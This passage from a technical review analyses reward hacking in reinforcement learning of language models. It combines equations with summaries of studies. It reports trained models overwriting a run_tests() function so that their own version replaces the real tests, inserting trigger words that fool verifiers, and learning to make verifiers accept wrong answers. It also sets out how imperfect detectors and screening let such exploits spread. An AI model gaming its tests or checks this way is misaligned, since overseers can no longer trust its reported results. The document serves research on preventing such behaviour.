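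Prime Intellect explains the pattern as competition between two gradients, in which the hidden word has more influence when the task score gives the model little to learn from. The toy equations support only part of this explanation. If a response's task score is independent of whether it contains the word, differences in task score add noise to the word's gradient but don't change its average. These differences can still slow the word's spread if the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, because varied task scores make the divisor larger.

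The table gives only one figure per setting. The two middling settings differ by 19 steps, and the slowest easy setting was just 7 steps ahead of the faster middling one, so the ordering is only suggestive. It applies to exploits that a model can add to a good answer, such as the irrelevant features that earned a bonus in the experiments of Wang, Hao and colleagues. When the exploit replaces the task, as with overwritten tests, the payoff gap is no reason to expect hacking on tasks that the model always solves.

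### Verifiers that make random errors

An exploit can earn reward only if the verifier accepts something that it should reject. The simplest theory of such errors treats them as random. *Rate or Fate?* sums up a verifier in one number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses at the same rate.

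The derivation needs only the two-action model. Correct responses earn the true-positive rate on average, and wrong ones earn the false-positive rate, so the payoff gap in favour of wrong responses is −J. If p is the probability of a wrong response and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO gives, up to a constant factor,

rate of change of p = −(J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

The paper compares its dynamics to natural selection, but when there are two kinds of response, those dynamics follow the softmax law with a different gap and the extra division by σ.

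The sign of J determines what the policy learns. If J is positive, wrong responses die out and the policy learns the task. If J is zero, the average update is zero and the policy drifts at random. If J is negative, the policy learns to give wrong responses. As long as J is positive, verifier errors change how quickly the policy learns but not what it eventually learns.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The table shows the results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

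| J | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Training had opposite effects on either side of J = 0. A verifier that accepts 60% of wrong programs and 50% of correct ones destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while one that accepts 70% of wrong programs and every correct one still improved it a little. The runs were too short to test the other prediction, that every verifier with positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy.

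### An accurate verifier with one reliable exploit

Randomly flipping a verifier's verdicts gives the policy nothing to exploit, because no kind of wrong response passes more often than any other. But real verifiers usually make the same mistake every time they see the same kind of response. The false-positive rate can be tiny even if the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong response, because the rate is an average over all the wrong responses the policy currently writes, and that kind may be rare among them.

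The toy case is an extreme example. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct response, rejects every ordinary failure and always accepts the exploit. The policy starts with 9% honest attempts, 1% exploits and 90% outright failures. Since one honest attempt in five fails, 92.8% of its responses are wrong, and the verifier accepts about 1% of those. J is therefore about 0.99, close to the perfect score of 1.

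| Honest | Exploit | Outright failure | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 83% | 0.17 |
| 1% | 99% | 0% | 99.8% | 0.002 |

J falls almost to zero as the policy moves towards the exploit. It never becomes negative, because the verifier accepts every correct response and at most all of the wrong ones. The policy still ends up exploiting the reward nearly every time.

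The theory fails here because it assumes that the verifier treats all wrong responses alike. It also compares correct responses with wrong ones, whereas the policy's choice is between an honest attempt and the exploit. A correct response earns 1, the same as the exploit, but an honest attempt produces one only four times in five.

Experiments with repeatable errors support this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums of long decimal numbers. With a clean verifier, accuracy rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result, as *Rate or Fate?* predicts. The researchers then made the verifier accept any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off below the clean result.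 When the word was "python", they wrote code, made up its output and gave that as the answer, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. This collapse could occur even when the verifier's initial false-positive rate was very low.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues compared the true reward of responses containing a given phrase with that of the model's other responses. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases that went with worse answers tended to cause a collapse, while common phrases that went with better answers tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases that went with worse answers usually became rarer still and did no harm.

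Another pair of runs shows that a verifier's average error rate can be a poor guide to training results. One verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. The other accepted such answers on only one side, so it made fewer errors, but training with it gave worse results. The researchers suggest that the one-sided errors led the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

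A verifier that rejects correct answers can look alarming but do less damage than one that accepts wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues also built a verifier to reject every answer in English, including correct ones. At first it rejected nearly every correct answer, so J was close to 0. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic. The OLMo model kept answering in English but added repetitive words that fooled the language detector.

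### Test suites that accept real bugs

The errors in both studies were planted deliberately. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined errors already present in a widely used set of tests, and registered the main predictions before the data existed. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+ adds about 105 more tests per problem. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests as the reward and another with the extra tests, using the same 250 problems, and repeated the comparison with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from three families. Each group had five runs of 400 steps.

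Exploitation of the weak tests did not grow during training. In the Qwen runs, the share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests went from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from noise. The share was also flat in the Llama runs, and it declined in the DeepSeek runs. On held-out problems, the Qwen models trained with the extra tests finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead of those trained without them, and Zhang could rule out an average difference larger than 0.75 points.

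Some of the extra tests are faulty, so a program can fail them and still be correct. Zhang therefore checked all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that failed the extra tests against written rules and found real bugs in 47.6% of them. The figures for the DeepSeek and Llama runs were 45.4% and 62.8%. So close to half, or more, of the reward for programs that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones went to programs that did not work.

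Most of this reward came from a predictable set of problems. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the Qwen model and marked the 77 problems where at least one program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of accepted programs on those problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for 18 problems would have removed about half of this reward.

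Zhang reads the lack of growth as agreement with *Rate or Fate?*, since a weak test suite that still passes correct programs more often than wrong ones has a positive J. But that theory predicts that wrong programs die out, and their share fell in only one of the three families. The payoff gap suggests a simpler explanation. The accepted wrong programs looked like genuine attempts that contained a bug. When one appears in the same group as a correct program, both earn 1 and have the same advantage, so the update does not favor the bug. Writing bugs that the three tests miss is also hard to learn as a general strategy, unlike an exploit, because the bug differs from problem to problem.

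The details fit this account. All 55 wrong programs that Zhang confirmed from the largest persistent source of bugs differed from one another. The untrained models already made the same characteristic errors, and the tests selected them. Training can still favor a bug on problems where the model rarely writes a correct program, because every accepted response in a group may then be wrong. This happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with any accepted program. Longer runs of 800 steps showed no growth either, although a moderate rise could have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

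We can therefore learn little from this result about exploits that work on many problems, such as the always-equal object that Beigi, Jin and Huang's model came to rely on. Zhang found no signs of such tricks among the wrongly accepted programs. But a program using an always-equal object might have passed the extra tests too, and Zhang's method would then have counted the program as correct.

### Errors shared across prompts

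Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether it matters if a verifier accepts the same wrong answer on many prompts in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each one, the verifier accepted the correct product and exactly one wrong answer, so the false-positive rate stayed the same while they varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer.

Before reinforcement learning, the hacked share (the fraction of accepted responses that were wrong) was about 13%. When each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, the share fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64 prompts, the share ended at 16% on average, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. Sharing a wrong answer across prompts had a much stronger effect with sampled GRPO. There, the hacked share rose by 66 percentage points when every prompt accepted the same wrong answer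 and fell by 10 points when each wrong answer worked on only one prompt.

This happens because the prompts share parameters. Training on a prompt where the wrong answer is rewarded raises that answer's probability, and training on a prompt where it isn't rewarded lowers it, because a reward of 0 is below the average. Each update also changes the answer's probability on the other prompts. If the answer is rewarded on only one prompt, updates from the other 63 therefore counteract the increase, which doesn't happen if it is rewarded on every prompt. When the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the network, the number of prompts that shared the answer no longer mattered.

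Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why studies of faulty verifiers disagree. The bugs in Zhang's experiment were specific to each problem, while editing a test file works on every problem. Li and colleagues have not tested the idea on a large language model, and in their experiment a shared error means that the same answer works on several prompts. A list of eastbound trains contains different names on every task, so the tasks share a method but not an answer. The result also depends on the learning rate. More sharing always led to more hacking in the runs that converged, but at high learning rates even an answer that worked on only one prompt could become more common.

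The same experiment shows why counting a verifier's errors is a poor guide to which ones to fix. Li and colleagues gave each prompt two wrong answers that the verifier accepted, one common to all prompts and one specific to that prompt, and then removed one kind or the other. Both repairs eliminated the same number of errors. At the learning rate they would have chosen based on the verifier's reward, true accuracy was 98.7% after they removed the common answer and 90.9% after they removed the specific ones. At a learning rate three times higher, the difference was 38 percentage points, yet the verifier's reward was at least 0.97 after both repairs.

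## Reward size, normalisation and the pull toward the starting model

A designer can score a passing program as 1 or 100 and a failing one as 0 or −4. Whether these choices affect reward hacking depends on how the algorithm uses the rewards. The plain policy gradient compares them only with each other, GRPO also divides by their spread within a group, and a KL penalty weighs them against how far the model has moved from the starting model.

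### Shifting and rescaling every reward

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect training, because the baseline shifts by the same amount and the advantages stay the same. Multiplying every reward by a positive number k multiplies every advantage by k. Geodesic points out that in the plain policy gradient, this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by k. With average rewards of 0, 8 and 10 for failure, honest work and the exploit, the toy policy follows the same path as with 0, 0.8 and 1, but ten times as fast.

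So the path depends only on the exploit's lead over honest attempts relative to the full range of rewards. In the toy case this ratio is 0.2. It is the same with a verifier that gives 1 for a pass and −4 for a failure, even though that verifier looks much stricter. Honest attempts that succeed four times in five then average 0, so the exploit leads by 1 out of a range of 5. To change the path, a designer has to change the exploit's reward relative to honest work, for example by penalising exploits that a monitor catches.

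These rules have some practical exceptions. A constant reward at every step of a game favours longer episodes, so it changes which behaviour gets more reward. Rescaling has little effect under Adam, whose steps already adjust for it. With a plain optimiser, very large advantages can make single updates too big, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The policy may then depart from the smooth path that the equations describe.

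### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's division removes the scale of the rewards separately in each group. Suppose that G − 1 responses to a prompt all earn r, and one exploit earns r + g. The group's mean is r + g/G, so the exploit is g(G − 1)/G above it. The standard deviation is g√(G − 1)/G, which is also proportional to g. The gap therefore cancels:

advantage of the exploit = [g(G − 1)/G] / [g√(G − 1)/G] = √(G − 1)

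| Exploit's lead over seven equal rewards | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.175 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 2.65 |

Some programs compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator instead of G, which gives 2.47 for a group of eight. Most programs also add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails only when the lead is about as small as that constant.

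A lead of 0.01 has this large an effect only if the other rewards are equal. If they have a standard deviation of 0.4, it adds only about 0.025 to the exploit's advantage. The danger is therefore greatest when the responses to a prompt all fail or all succeed and the reward also has a graded component, such as a style bonus or a judge's score.

With a pass-or-fail verifier, the division has a milder effect, because the exploit gains an advantage only in groups where some response fails. In a group of one exploit and seven honest attempts that each succeed 80% of the time, the division raises the exploit's average advantage from 0.175 to 0.42. If honest attempts succeed 99% of the time, the division raises it from 0.009 to 0.026. The division therefore increases the advantage two- or threefold, but the advantage still shrinks as honest attempts succeed more often.

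### A small bonus that took over training

The cancellation has serious effects in practice. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. An agent earned a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted its next observation, and it received a small bonus if its prediction score rose or a small deduction if the score fell. These amounts largely cancelled out over an episode, so they could change the episode's total reward by at most 0.1.

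Every run that kept this bonus and the ordinary division collapsed. The agents ended up making perfect predictions but completing no tasks, and they used all 50 steps of every episode. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate began to fall steadily at about training step 45 and reached zero by step 85.

The same algebra explains this. When every attempt in a group fails, the bonus supplies most of the variation, and the division scales that variation up to full size. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 each time, and success ended at 0% or 1%. (The advantages exceed 2.65 because the program normalised up to 200 individual steps together.) When Wang removed only the division, success ended at 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training without the bonus. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt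 failed also prevented the collapse, though success reached only 39.6%.

Phasing out the bonus early, while the agent was still improving, prevented the collapse, but removing the division after the collapse did not restore the agent's ability.

This is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse, although many variants had only one run. It is weaker evidence about exploits in general. A random bonus with the same variance, which the agent could not influence, lowered success to 23.4% without causing a complete collapse. Some of the damage therefore came from amplified noise, and the rest seems to have required a bonus the agent could learn to control.

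### Methods that drop the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which, like RLOO, does not divide by the standard deviation. The paper removed this division because it gives questions different weights depending on their difficulty. The variant DAPO discards groups with a standard deviation of zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that all three methods adjust the same quantity. Discarding uniform groups helps against a tiny bonus only if the program checks the task score alone. If it checks the total reward, the bonus makes the rewards vary within the group, so the group is kept.

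Most other evidence on the division concerns noise rather than exploits. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that, with the division, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 give about the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its test, dropping the division sped up improvement and raised peak rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a noisy reward model scored them, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. This fits the arithmetic above, since a reward model rarely gives two responses identical scores, and almost any quirk in its scoring can separate otherwise equal responses.

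### The optimum under a KL penalty

Many training runs also charge the policy for moving away from the starting model. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

where π0 is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π0), is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over the responses that the current policy samples. It is zero at the start of training and grows as the policy changes.

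The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in full. At the optimum, a small change in any response's probability must leave the objective unchanged, subject to the probabilities summing to one. With a constant λ for that condition, this gives

r(y) − β × [log(π(y)/π0(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

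and so π(y) is proportional to π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Dividing the exploit's probability by that of honest work removes the constants:

final odds of exploit to honest work = initial odds × exp(gap / β)

In the toy case, take an exploit that starts out a thousand times rarer than honest work.

| β | Exploit's final share |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.03 | 44% |
| 0.02 | 96% |
| 0.01 | more than 99.99% |

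The exploit stays in the minority only if β is greater than 0.2 / ln(1,000), or about 0.029. Without a penalty, its initial rarity would only delay its takeover. This minimum β depends on the logarithm of the initial odds, so making the exploit ten times rarer lowers the threshold only to 0.022.

Here the size of the rewards matters. Multiplying them all by ten raises the threshold to 0.29, so a penalty of 0.1, which was more than enough before, no longer prevents the exploit. A value of β therefore means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

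The usual version of GRPO adds the KL penalty separately, after dividing the rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the threshold depends on the gap divided by that standard deviation. In the toy case with large groups, this raises the threshold from 0.029 to about 0.095. Rescaling the rewards then has no effect on the threshold, but the threshold differs between prompts, so a penalty that is strong enough on one prompt can be too weak on another where the rewards vary less.

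The formula also assumes that an honest attempt is a single action with a fixed chance of success. If the policy could tell in advance which honest responses the verifier would accept, it could produce only those. Their reward would equal the exploit's, so the optimal policy would keep the starting model's odds between them and the exploit. A real network is somewhere between these two cases, and it may also fail to reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, a network can more easily concentrate on a few accepted responses than reproduce the right mixture of all of them.

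The direction of the divergence also matters a lot. Some methods penalise KL(π0 ‖ π), which averages over the starting model's responses. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under this penalty, the combined share of all strategies except the highest-reward one is at most (β / gap) times its initial value. In the toy case, the exploit becomes the majority strategy whenever β is below about 0.1, almost regardless of how rare it was at the start. This is because the starting model hardly ever produced the exploit, so its responses carry little information about how common the exploit has become.

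### Rewards with extreme errors

The toy exploit earns at most 1, but a learned reward model can make much larger errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) asks whether a KL penalty still helps with errors that large. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The answer depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

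If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policy reaches any average reward you like at as small a KL divergence as you like. The construction makes responses with rewards above some large number t slightly more common, with a total probability of c/t. They then add at least about c to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / (initial probability of a reward above t)]

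Suppose the starting model gives responses with a reward of at least t with probability 1/t², which is a heavy tail, and training raises that probability to 10/t. With t = 1,000, the trained policy gives such responses 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.08. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.00015, and the average reward still rises by at least 10. If the initial probability were exp(−t), a light tail, the divergence would stay near 10 however large t became.

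The policy in this construction behaves almost exactly like the starting model, except for rare responses with enormous proxy scores. Its proxy reward is therefore very high, but its true reward is no better than the starting model's. However, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

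They then tested two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B, were roughly normal, so their tail was light. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores also suggested a light tail. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that current KL penalties don't fail because of heavy tails, but two models are a small sample, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

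This failure cannot occur when the reward is bounded, as it is with a pass-or-fail verifier. But the ordinary threshold still applies, so an exploit that earns only 0.2 more reward than honest work becomes the dominant behaviour if β is small enough.

### Which distance to penalise

For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing the probabilities of responses is enough to measure how far it has moved from the starting policy. An agent that acts over many steps can stay close to the starting policy at each step and still end up somewhere very different. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the starting policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

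They therefore penalise differences in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy does things that the starting policy almost never did. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r over the starting policy's behaviour, the objective to maximise is

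proxy return − λ × √χ², with λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the starting policy. The penalty grows in proportion to the rewards, so rescaling them changes nothing. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

When the only options are honest work and the exploit, √χ² equals |p − p0| / √(p0(1 − p0)), which rises linearly as the exploit's probability p increases from its starting value p0. The optimal policy therefore either stays where it started or moves entirely to the exploit. For the thousand-to-one exploit with a gap of 0.2, it moves if λ is below about 0.006 and stays if λ is above that.

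Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments, four of which involve many steps. The table gives the median true reward (in thousands, higher is better) over five runs for two of them.

| Training | Glucose control | Traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 |
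| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 |

In the glucose task, the usual KL penalty prevented the disaster but did not improve on the starting policy, while the new penalty achieved most of the possible gain. In the language-model experiment, where the two ways of comparing policies coincide, switching from KL to chi-squared made a smaller difference (16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, from a start of 16.37). These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which would be hard to find without measuring the true reward, although Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the new penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

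### Clipping and reshaping rewards

Designers can also change the reward function so that very high scores count for less. The most direct comparison is in Fu, Zhao and colleagues' (2025) *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on scores from a reward model and had another language model compare its responses with those of the starting model. With the unmodified scores, the reward kept rising while the responses got much worse. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the problem, as did putting a lower ceiling on the reward.

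They then compared several transformations. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model on the AlpacaEval benchmark, adjusted for length. A rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 0.1% |
| Standardised by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0% |
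| Log-sigmoid of the lead over a high reference score | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over reference responses | 70.8% |

The sigmoid works by shrinking gaps between high scores. If one response scores 5 above the reference and another scores 3 above it, the sigmoid reduces the gap between them from 2 to 0.04. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preferences stopped tracking quality above about 0.8 on the sigmoid's scale, so a designer would want to shrink gaps in that range. Clipping probably failed because its limits moved with the running mean, so the ceiling rose with the scores.

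Minimum-maximum rescaling worked and dividing by the standard deviation failed, although both only shift and rescale the rewards, which at any one moment leaves the relative gaps between them unchanged. The most likely explanation is the KL penalty. Minimum-maximum rescaling divides by the full range, which gives smaller rewards than dividing by the standard deviation, so the same β pulls the model harder towards the starting model. Fu and colleagues did not test this, and the size of the rewards could also have affected PPO's second network, which predicts them. The protection was temporary, since the win rate under minimum-maximum rescaling fell during a second pass through the data, while the win rate under the sigmoid held steady.

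Results under GRPO were less clear. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with unmodified scores and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B did not hack the reward in either case, and finished slightly higher without the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues attribute the sigmoid's smaller effect to the absence of a second network. GRPO also divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which may contribute because it spreads out rewards that the sigmoid has squeezed together.

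None of these transformations can help with a pass-or-fail verifier. Any increasing function of a two-valued reward only shifts and rescales it, and an exploit still gets the same reward as a genuine success.

### What experiments have not yet varied

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) covers 15 environments and five algorithms, and reports less hacking when rewards are dense and well aligned with the true objective. The study did not vary the size of rewards, and there are reasons to give its findings little weight. It dates the start of hacking to episodes 200 to 800, but its 15,247 episodes come to only about 20 per run, given ten runs for each of the 75 combinations of environment and algorithm. The researchers' own detectors, not human experts, labelled 13,091 of the episodes. Some of those detectors look for a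 weak relation between proxy and true reward, which makes the finding about alignment partly circular.

The experiments by Wang and by Fu and colleagues are better tests, but neither used an exploit with a known payoff and a known initial probability. A direct test would plant one such exploit in a coding environment and vary its reward lead over honest work from, say, 0.01 to 1, with and without the division and at several values of β. The equations predict that with neither the division nor a KL penalty, hacking should start much later as the lead shrinks. With the division, the size of the lead should hardly matter on prompts where the other responses tie. With a KL penalty, the exploit should never take over if its lead is below some threshold.

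## Penalties and screening when detection is imperfect

A designer who cannot remove a flaw from the reward can add a detector that flags suspected exploits during training. The detector might be another language model that reads each response, or a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the network's internal activity. The training program can subtract a penalty from a flagged rollout's reward, or it can screen out the rollout, excluding it from the update. Screening is much weaker than a penalty when the detector misses some exploits, because it doesn't lower the exploit's average reward.

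### How often a penalty must catch the exploit

Suppose the detector catches the exploit with probability d, and a caught exploit scores −P instead of 1. The exploit's expected reward is then

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−P) = 1 − d × (1 + P)

Honest attempts earn s on average, so the exploit stops paying when

d > (1 − s) / (1 + P)

In the toy case, where honest attempts succeed 80% of the time (s = 0.8), a penalty score of −1 works if the detector catches more than 10% of exploits. If honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, the detector must catch more than 40%. Lowering the penalty score to −3 reduces that threshold to 20%.

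Detection below the threshold still slows the spread of an exploit. If the detector in the toy case catches only 5% of exploits and P is 1, the exploit earns 0.9, which halves the payoff gap. An exploit that starts at 1% then takes about 540 time units, instead of 270, to become as likely as honest work.

Because s differs between prompts, the same penalty can be strong enough on easy prompts and too weak on hard ones. On a prompt that the policy never solves, the detector has to catch more than 1/(1 + P) of the exploits, or more than half when P is 1.

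### What false alarms cost

Suppose the detector also flags honest attempts, with probability f, and training subtracts 1 + P from every flagged rollout. Honest attempts now earn s − f × (1 + P), and the exploit stops paying when

d − f > (1 − s) / (1 + P)

Each extra percentage point of false alarms therefore requires another percentage point of detection.

| Honest success rate | Score of a caught exploit | Detection needed, no false alarms | Detection needed, 10% false alarms | Honest reward, 10% false alarms |
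|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1 | 10% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | −3 | 20% | 30% | −0.2 |

The last row shows the danger of a large penalty. Honest attempts earn −0.2 on average, while a response that makes no real attempt and never gets flagged earns 0, so the policy does best by giving up. To avoid both giving up and hacking, the penalty must satisfy

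(1 − s) / (d − f) < 1 + P < s / f

A penalty can meet both conditions only if f, the fraction of honest attempts flagged, is less than s × d, where s is the fraction of honest attempts that succeed and d is the fraction of exploits caught. For example, if honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and the detector catches half of the exploits, it must flag fewer than 10% of honest attempts.

### Why screening only slows the exploit

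Screening discards caught exploits, but those that escape keep their full reward. In the softmax model, the exploit's logit then moves at the rate

(1 − d) × π(exploit) × (1 − R)

where R is the average reward of the rollouts that remain. This is the usual expression multiplied by 1 − d. It stays positive as long as some of the remaining rollouts earn less than 1, so the exploit keeps gaining.

Consider two actions with a payoff gap of 0.2 and a detector that catches 90% of exploits. If training discards the caught exploits, they have no effect on learning, and an exploit that starts at 1% becomes as likely as honest work after about 2,600 time units. If training instead gives caught exploits a reward of 0, the exploit earns only 0.1 on average and dies out. Each caught exploit then has a negative advantage, which makes the exploit less likely.

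### A direct comparison

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched off. The training set had 992 medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(). If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real tests. The prompts contained no mention of this loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of responses.

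Each setting had three runs of 200 GRPO steps with different random seeds. Without intervention, the model began hacking after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. The trained models hacked 79% of the time on test problems, and another 14% of the time they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers tried five detectors. One had perfect labels, and two had the same labels with random errors that cut accuracy to 90% and 70%. The fourth was a probe, and the fifth was the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a judge. The table gives results on test problems where the text reports them, and otherwise the number of runs that hacked.

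| Detector | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| 90% accurate | 15% hacking, 1 of 3 runs hacked | More hacking than with the penalty |
| 70% accurate | No run above 20% hacking | More hacking than with the penalty |
| Probe | 0% hacking, no runs hacked | 1 of 3 runs hacked |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No run above 20% hacking | 2 of 3 runs hacked |

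Penalties did better than screening with every detector, as the payoff argument predicts, but the samples are small. Across all detectors, 4 of 15 screening runs ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with 1 of 15 penalty runs. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

False alarms can make matters worse, as they did in one of the screening failures. The probe came to flag more than half of all rollouts, which left few in each batch, and the exploits it missed soon dominated the updates.

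### The effect on coding ability

The untrained model solved about 12% of the test problems. With perfect labels, both penalties and screening produced models that coded better than those trained ordinarily in an environment without the loophole, which surprised the researchers, who could not explain it. Coding scores fell as detectors became less accurate. At equal accuracy, scores were about 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). The judge harmed coding performance most; it caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits, but its overall accuracy during training was only about 50%.

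*Steering RL Training* attributes the harm from penalties to GRPO's single reward for a whole response, which means that a false alarm also penalises good code. Random errors hit correct and incorrect programs equally often, so they don't change the average gap in reward between the two. But they add noise and increase the standard deviation by which GRPO divides the advantages. With screening, such errors only remove some data. A judge whose mistakes follow a pattern can do more harm, because it may consistently penalise a style of honest solution.

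The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which the model's training instructions permit or request the exploit and are removed afterwards. This gave modest protection that varied a lot between runs. Some models rarely hacked once the instructions were gone, while others hacked almost as much as they would have without inoculation. The most protective prompt also reduced coding performance the most.

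### Checking the threshold against the runs

The rewards in this experiment were 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty was 3. A caught exploit therefore kept 0.5, the same as an ordinary wrong program, which corresponds to P = 0 in the toy case. With the 90% accurate detector, the exploit's average reward was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

At the start, the model solved about 20% of the training problems. An honest attempt then earned 0.5 for formatting and an average of 0.6 for correctness, and lost an average of 0.3 to false alarms. The total was also 0.8, so the penalty started almost exactly at the break-even point.

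The average reward for honest work rose as the model improved, and Wong and colleagues estimate that it was about 1.25 once the solve rate reached 35%. The exploit still had a higher average reward on any problem that the model solved less than 20% of the time, and the model did turn to hacking in one of the three runs. In that run, a few exploits escaped detection around step 50 and raised the exploit's average reward well above its expected value. By about step 100, exploits made up roughly 20% of rollouts. Wong and colleagues suggest that a penalty of 4 would have prevented this, since the exploit would then have averaged −0.1, less than the reward for a wrong program.

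The results with the 70% accurate detector fit the theory less well. Its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by only 0.4, so the exploit should have earned more reward than an honest attempt on every problem with a solve rate below 60%. Yet none of the three penalty runs ended with much hacking, which may be because they were too short. On the toy scale, the exploit's initial lead over the average response was 0.4, compared with 0.8 without a penalty, so we would expect it to spread about half as fast. Hacking took 80 to 100 steps to emerge in the unpenalised runs, so with the penalty it would emerge near the end of a 200-step run.

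### Longer runs and larger penalties

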